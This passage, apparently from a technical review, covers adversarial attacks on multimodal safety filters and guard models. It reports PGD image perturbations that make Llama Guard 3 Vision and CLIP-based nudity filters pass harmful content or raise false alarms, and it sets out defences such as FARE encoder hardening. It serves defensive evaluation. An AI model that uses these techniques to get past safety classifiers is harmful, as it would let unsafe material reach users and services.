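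That shows text-generating classifiers aren't naturally immune to PGD. It doesn't prove that LLaVA and InstructBLIP would fail at 0.01, because Shi's team allowed a budget three times as large and, by default, 2,000 steps instead of 100. Rerunning the UnsafeBench attacks with more steps, several step sizes and random restarts would be a better test. Until then, the vision-language figures are loose upper bounds and a poor basis for choosing between types of filter.

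### What developers report about their guard models

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) report a white-box test of Meta's own guard model. The model takes an image together with text, and can classify either a user's prompt or an AI system's written response to it. Meta says it isn't meant to classify images on their own. The researchers used PGD to change only the image, trying to make the guard classify a harmful conversation as safe. Each test used 100 conversations.

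| What the guard judges | No attack | 8/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: harmful ones called safe | 21% | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| Response: harmful ones called safe | 6% | 22% | 27% | 27% |

The guard caught 79 of the 100 harmful prompts without an attack and 30 with an attack at 8/255. UnsafeBench's robust accuracy counts only decisions that were right before the attack, so the guard scored about 0.38 on prompts (30 of 79) and 0.83 on responses (78 of 94).

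The guard did better on responses because it relied mainly on the text of the response, which the attack couldn't alter. This helps a chat service, where the harm is in what the system writes, but not a service that has to decide whether the picture itself is acceptable.

Harmful text also explains why the attack didn't fool the guard every time, even with an unlimited budget. That would normally suggest a broken attack, but here the user's text stayed the same, and some of it may have been harmful with any image.

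The result at 8/255 may understate the classifiers' weakness. The attack moved each pixel value by 0.1 per step. If that step size is on the same scale as the budget of about 0.03, a single step crosses the entire permitted range. Projection then puts nearly every pixel value at an edge of that range, so PGD skips the values in between.

Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound on the guard's vulnerability in practice, because real attackers would know less. That is plausible for an outsider who can't see the response. But the weights are public, and for an attacker who uses them, a limited PGD run gives only a lower bound on the guard's vulnerability. The team advises operators to check both prompts and responses, consider adversarial training, limit the use of images where safety is critical, and add a text-only filter.

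Later reports contain less about attacks. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for the successor to Llama Guard 3 Vision, warns that adversarial attacks could bypass the guard but doesn't report how often they succeed. For conversations with one image, it reports that the guard flags 41% of harmful responses and 9% of harmless ones. The card puts this recall 10 points above that of Llama Guard 3 Vision, so the older model caught about 31% of harmful responses, compared with 92% in its own paper. The two internal test sets evidently differ a great deal, and the newer figures weight every category equally, so an operator can't safely compare guard models across reports, even reports from the same company.

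*ShieldGemma 2* uses "robust" and "adversarial" in another sense. Google's team generated borderline images from prompts designed to make an earlier model err, and added them to the training data. This raised the F1 score from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence, but made no difference for sexual content. These gains are on difficult but unperturbed images, so they provide little evidence about robustness to PGD, which can start from an image that is easy to classify.

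### When the attacker wants a false alarm

Chi and colleagues mention in a footnote that an attacker could also make the guard flag a safe conversation, but they say this doesn't seem a useful goal. Shi and colleagues disagree, because someone who wants to disrupt a service could post perturbed pictures of pets or landscapes online, and the service would then reject requests from users who innocently upload them. If this happened often, the operator might loosen the filter or switch it off.

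The attacker in this case doesn't know what users will write alongside the picture. At 8/255, the attack on the output word "unsafe" caused false alarms on 55% to 64% of realistic requests that the attacker hadn't prepared for. The team's own attack, designed for unknown requests, reached 70% to 81%. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, compressing the image as a JPEG first lowered this attack's success rate only from 78% to 71%, and smoothing lowered it to 61%. If an attacker expected these steps and included them in the attack, the success rate might fall less.

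Perturbations made for one guard caused false alarms on another less than 4% of the time, which the team attributes to the guards' different image encoders. An operator could therefore run two unrelated guards. Blocking an image when either guard flags it makes it harder for unsafe images to get through, because a perturbation has to fool both guards, but an attacker who wants false alarms needs to fool only one. Blocking an image only when both guards flag it has the opposite effects.

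The low transfer rate may also understate the risk, because each attack was optimised against one guard and not designed to fool the others. Single-surrogate attacks on watermarks often failed to transfer too, until Hu's team optimised one perturbation against dozens of decoders together. An attacker with the weights of both guards could try the same approach.

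## Hardening a nudity filter through its image encoder

Running two filters adds little protection if both use the same image encoder. Four of the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench start from CLIP's embedding, and anyone can download CLIP. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make the encoder itself more robust by retraining it with PGD, then tested it in a filter for sexual images.

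### Why one encoder exposes many filters

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and a text about the same thing get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

A developer can turn the image encoder into a filter by adding a head, a small trained network that reads the embedding. LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B dataset, trained a four-layer head on 240,000 images to separate safe pictures from unsafe ones. LAION used this detector to filter 176 million images out of LAION-5B, about 3% of the total. Someone who can fool the detector could get unsafe images into later versions of the dataset.

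If φ is the encoder and h is the head, the detector's score for an image x is h(φ(x)). An attacker may not have h, but if a perturbed image has nearly the same embedding as a harmless picture, almost any head will give the two similar scores. The attacker therefore needs only φ, and one perturbation may work on every filter built on the same version of CLIP.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) perturbed images to spoil the captions of one vision-language model, OpenFlamingo. They then tested LLaVA on the same images, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's captioning score fell from about 115 to 26.

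### Training the encoder to hold its embedding still

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed the defence that Croce's team later used, called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). It starts with the published encoder, φ₀, and adjusts a copy of it, φ, to

minimise over φ: the sum over all images x of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

This is the MIT team's saddle-point problem with a different loss. The original embedding φ₀(x) replaces the correct label y, and a squared distance replaces the cross-entropy. The frozen encoder computes φ₀(x) from the image itself, so the training needs no labels or captions. Each round works as follows:

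1. Compute φ₀(x) for each clean image.
2. Run PGD on the pixels to push φ(x + δ) as far as possible from φ₀(x).
3. Adjust φ to bring the perturbed image's embedding back towards φ₀(x).

The second step is essentially the embedding attack from WAVES. The budget includes δ = 0, so a low loss also keeps the embedding of the clean image close to the original. A developer can then swap in the new encoder without retraining the head. Schlarmann's team also proved that CLIP's text encoder, ψ, remains usable. For any text t,

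|cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t))| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂ / ‖φ₀(x)‖₂

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 0.1.

An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. According to *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), such text-guided training works better on the classes it covers, while label-free training works better on new datasets. A nudity filter needs label-free training because ImageNet has no class for sexual images. In the 2025 study, when no attack was applied, the filter recognised 92.2% of unsafe images with a FARE encoder and 79.0% with a TeCoA encoder.

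### Attacking the filter in both directions

The filter in the main experiment gives each new image the class of its most similar reference image, measured by cosine similarity, and has no trained head. Croce and colleagues collected 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images as references. The suggestive class serves as a buffer for uncertain cases.

The attacker has the encoder but not the reference images. To make an unsafe image look safe, the attacker collects 16 other safe images and uses Auto-PGD to

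minimise the sum over the 16 images y of ‖u(x + δ) − u(y)‖₂²

where u is the embedding scaled to length 1. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a smaller distance means a higher similarity. To make a safe image look unsafe, the attacker uses 16 unsafe images instead. The attack ran for 200 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twice the budget used in training.

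The table gives the share of images the filter classified correctly. The CLIP model here is an open version with a convolutional encoder. DreamSim combines three encoders, fine-tuned on human judgements of which images look alike.

| Encoder | Unsafe images, no attack | Unsafe images, attacked | Safe images, no attack | Safe images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
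| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |

DreamSim's three encoders offered almost no protection, since an attacker can compute gradients through all of them at once. FARE made the filter much more robust, though less so for safe images than for unsafe ones. Under attack, the hardened filter still misclassified 34.2% of the safe images as unsafe.

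A misclassified unsafe image doesn't always get through, because the filter may label it suggestive. Under attack, the hardened filter labeled 18.6% of unsafe images safe, compared with 89.0% for ordinary CLIP. Without an attack, the hardened filter labeled 1.2% safe, compared with 0.2% for ordinary CLIP. An operator who also blocks suggestive images would therefore miss more unsafe images after switching to the hardened encoder when there is no attack.

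The 75.0% is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it may well be loose. The attack pulls the image towards 16 pictures at once, but the filter's decision depends on the single nearest reference. With one TeCoA encoder, the attack raised the share of unsafe images the filter recognised from 32.2% to 36.8%. The attack clearly worked better on the FARE encoder, but an attack aimed at the nearest safe picture might have worked better still.

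Croce's team also built a filter for pictures of guns. Under the attack that makes unsafe images look safe, it caught 92.4% of the gun pictures with the FARE encoder and 9.9% with ordinary CLIP. However, the test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, and the team had hardened the encoder on ImageNet. The MIT team found that adversarially trained networks can be far more robust on their training images than on new ones, so the 92.4% probably overstates how well the filter would withstand the attack on new pictures.

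### The LAION detector, with and without its head

Croce and colleagues tested two attacks on the LAION detector, both with a budget of 8/255. In the first, the attacker had only the CLIP encoder and used the 16-image attack, which reduced the detector's accuracy from 99.6% to 28.2% on unsafe images and from 98.2% to 13.1% on safe ones. In the second, the attacker also had the head and ran Auto-PGD through the whole detector, which reduced accuracy to 0% on both unsafe and safe images. Keeping the head secret therefore helps a little, but most unsafe images still get through.

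The next table compares filters under the encoder-only attack. The LAION detector has no "suggestive" class, so the team removed that class from the other filters, which raises some of their scores.

| Filter | Unsafe images, no attack | Unsafe images, attacked | Safe images, no attack | Safe images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| References, CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
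| References, CLIP with FARE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION detector and FARE filter together | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The combined filter in the last row blocks an image if either part flags it. To test it on unsafe images, the team attacked each part with a separate perturbation and counted the image as caught if either part still flagged it. A real attacker has to fool both parts with one perturbation, which is harder, so the team calls the result a lower bound on robustness. That holds only if the separate attacks are as strong as possible, and the attack on the LAION part wasn't. An attacker who has the head reduces that part's score to 0%, and the combined filter would then score 82.8% by the same count, the same as the FARE filter alone.

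The combination also makes false alarms easier for an attacker to cause and more common even without an attack. It wrongly blocks 10.4% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector. Croce's team considers this acceptable for cleaning a training dataset, where losing a harmless picture matters little. A social network with a million harmless uploads a day would probably disagree, because it would wrongly block 104,000 of them instead of 18,000.

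The most important gap is that the team reports no attack on the whole hardened filter, including its reference images. The hardened filter's 82.8% isn't comparable with the LAION detector's 0%, because the 82.8% was measured under the weaker attack. The hardened encoder also has a different design from the LAION detector's encoder, so the results don't show how much the LAION detector would gain from replacing it.

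### What the hardened encoder costs

The training takes little computation for adversarial training. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10 PGD steps per image and made two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The new encoder is the same size as the old one, so it needs no more computation to run. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that adversarial training from scratch requires far more computation for models of this kind.

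The loss of accuracy on clean images is harder to avoid. For the convolutional model, FARE lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 71.6% to 60.2% on average across 13 other datasets. The nudity filter lost much less accuracy, perhaps because distinguishing pornography from neutral pictures is easier than distinguishing one car model from another. A filter for hateful images, which require finer judgement, might lose more.

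Hardening improved clean accuracy on one task, choosing which of two pictures looks more like a third. Ordinary CLIP matched people's choices 87.2% of the time and the FARE version 90.6%. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses details that people can't see. They also started from a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result was noise, but with the hardened encoder it was a recognisable version of the photograph. After hardening, it was much more difficult to match a picture's embedding without producing something like the picture.

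A larger training budget gives more protection but reduces accuracy more. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for the larger CLIP model that Schlarmann's team used.

| Encoder | No attack | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

According to *LORE* (2025), larger budgets also make early training unstable. Newer methods have improved the trade-off without removing it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) hardens CLIP on captioned web images and reports better robustness than earlier methods, but one of its models averaged only 33.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255.

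The training covers only ℓ∞ changes, and protection against other changes is uneven. In the picture-comparison task, the convolutional FARE model kept 66.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 3, while ordinary CLIP scored zero. On a second comparison dataset, the FARE model kept only 6.0%. The filter tests used only ℓ∞ changes of at most 8/255.

A popular hardened encoder could also become a shared weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested LLaVA with several encoders. Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP worked on hardened encoders less than 1% of the time, but those made on one hardened encoder worked on a different one 24% to 35% of the time.

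### Reading the prompt as well as the picture

A service that generates images can check the user's prompt as well as the image. In *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, Muneer and Woo (2025) trained a filter that takes both as input. CLIP computes features for each, and a cross-attention layer combines them by using the text features to weight the image features. A final layer labels the pair safe or unsafe.

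The training data contained a million pairs of prompts and images, half of them unsafe. About 20,000 of the unsafe pairs, or 2% of the data, included perturbations made with MMA-Diffusion, an attack on both text and images. These perturbations stayed fixed during training, whereas FARE perturbs every training image against the current encoder.

On prompts written by people, the new filter reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the best rival. With one prompt per attempt, the MMA-Diffusion attack succeeded 54% to 75% of the time against three existing filters and 2.2% of the time against the new one.

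That result doesn't show robustness to a new attack, because the filter had trained on examples from MMA-Diffusion. The other four attacks changed only the text, and they had rarely beaten the older filters either. Muneer and Woo report no adaptive attack. An attacker with the weights could run PGD on the pixels through CLIP, the cross-attention layer and the final layer together, as Croce's team did with the LAION detector. Oddly, the new filter's published failure rate against two of the text attacks is lower when the attacker tries four prompts instead of one, although extra attempts should never hurt the attacker.

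Attackers can also manipulate the prompt. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that attacks on the text cut the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP's text encoder from 71.2% to 6.8% on one dataset. Hardening the text encoder raised accuracy under attack only to 23.2%. Reading the prompt may still help a service that generates images, since an attacker has to disguise both the request and the picture. A social network that checks uploads usually has no prompt to read, so its filter depends on the image encoder.
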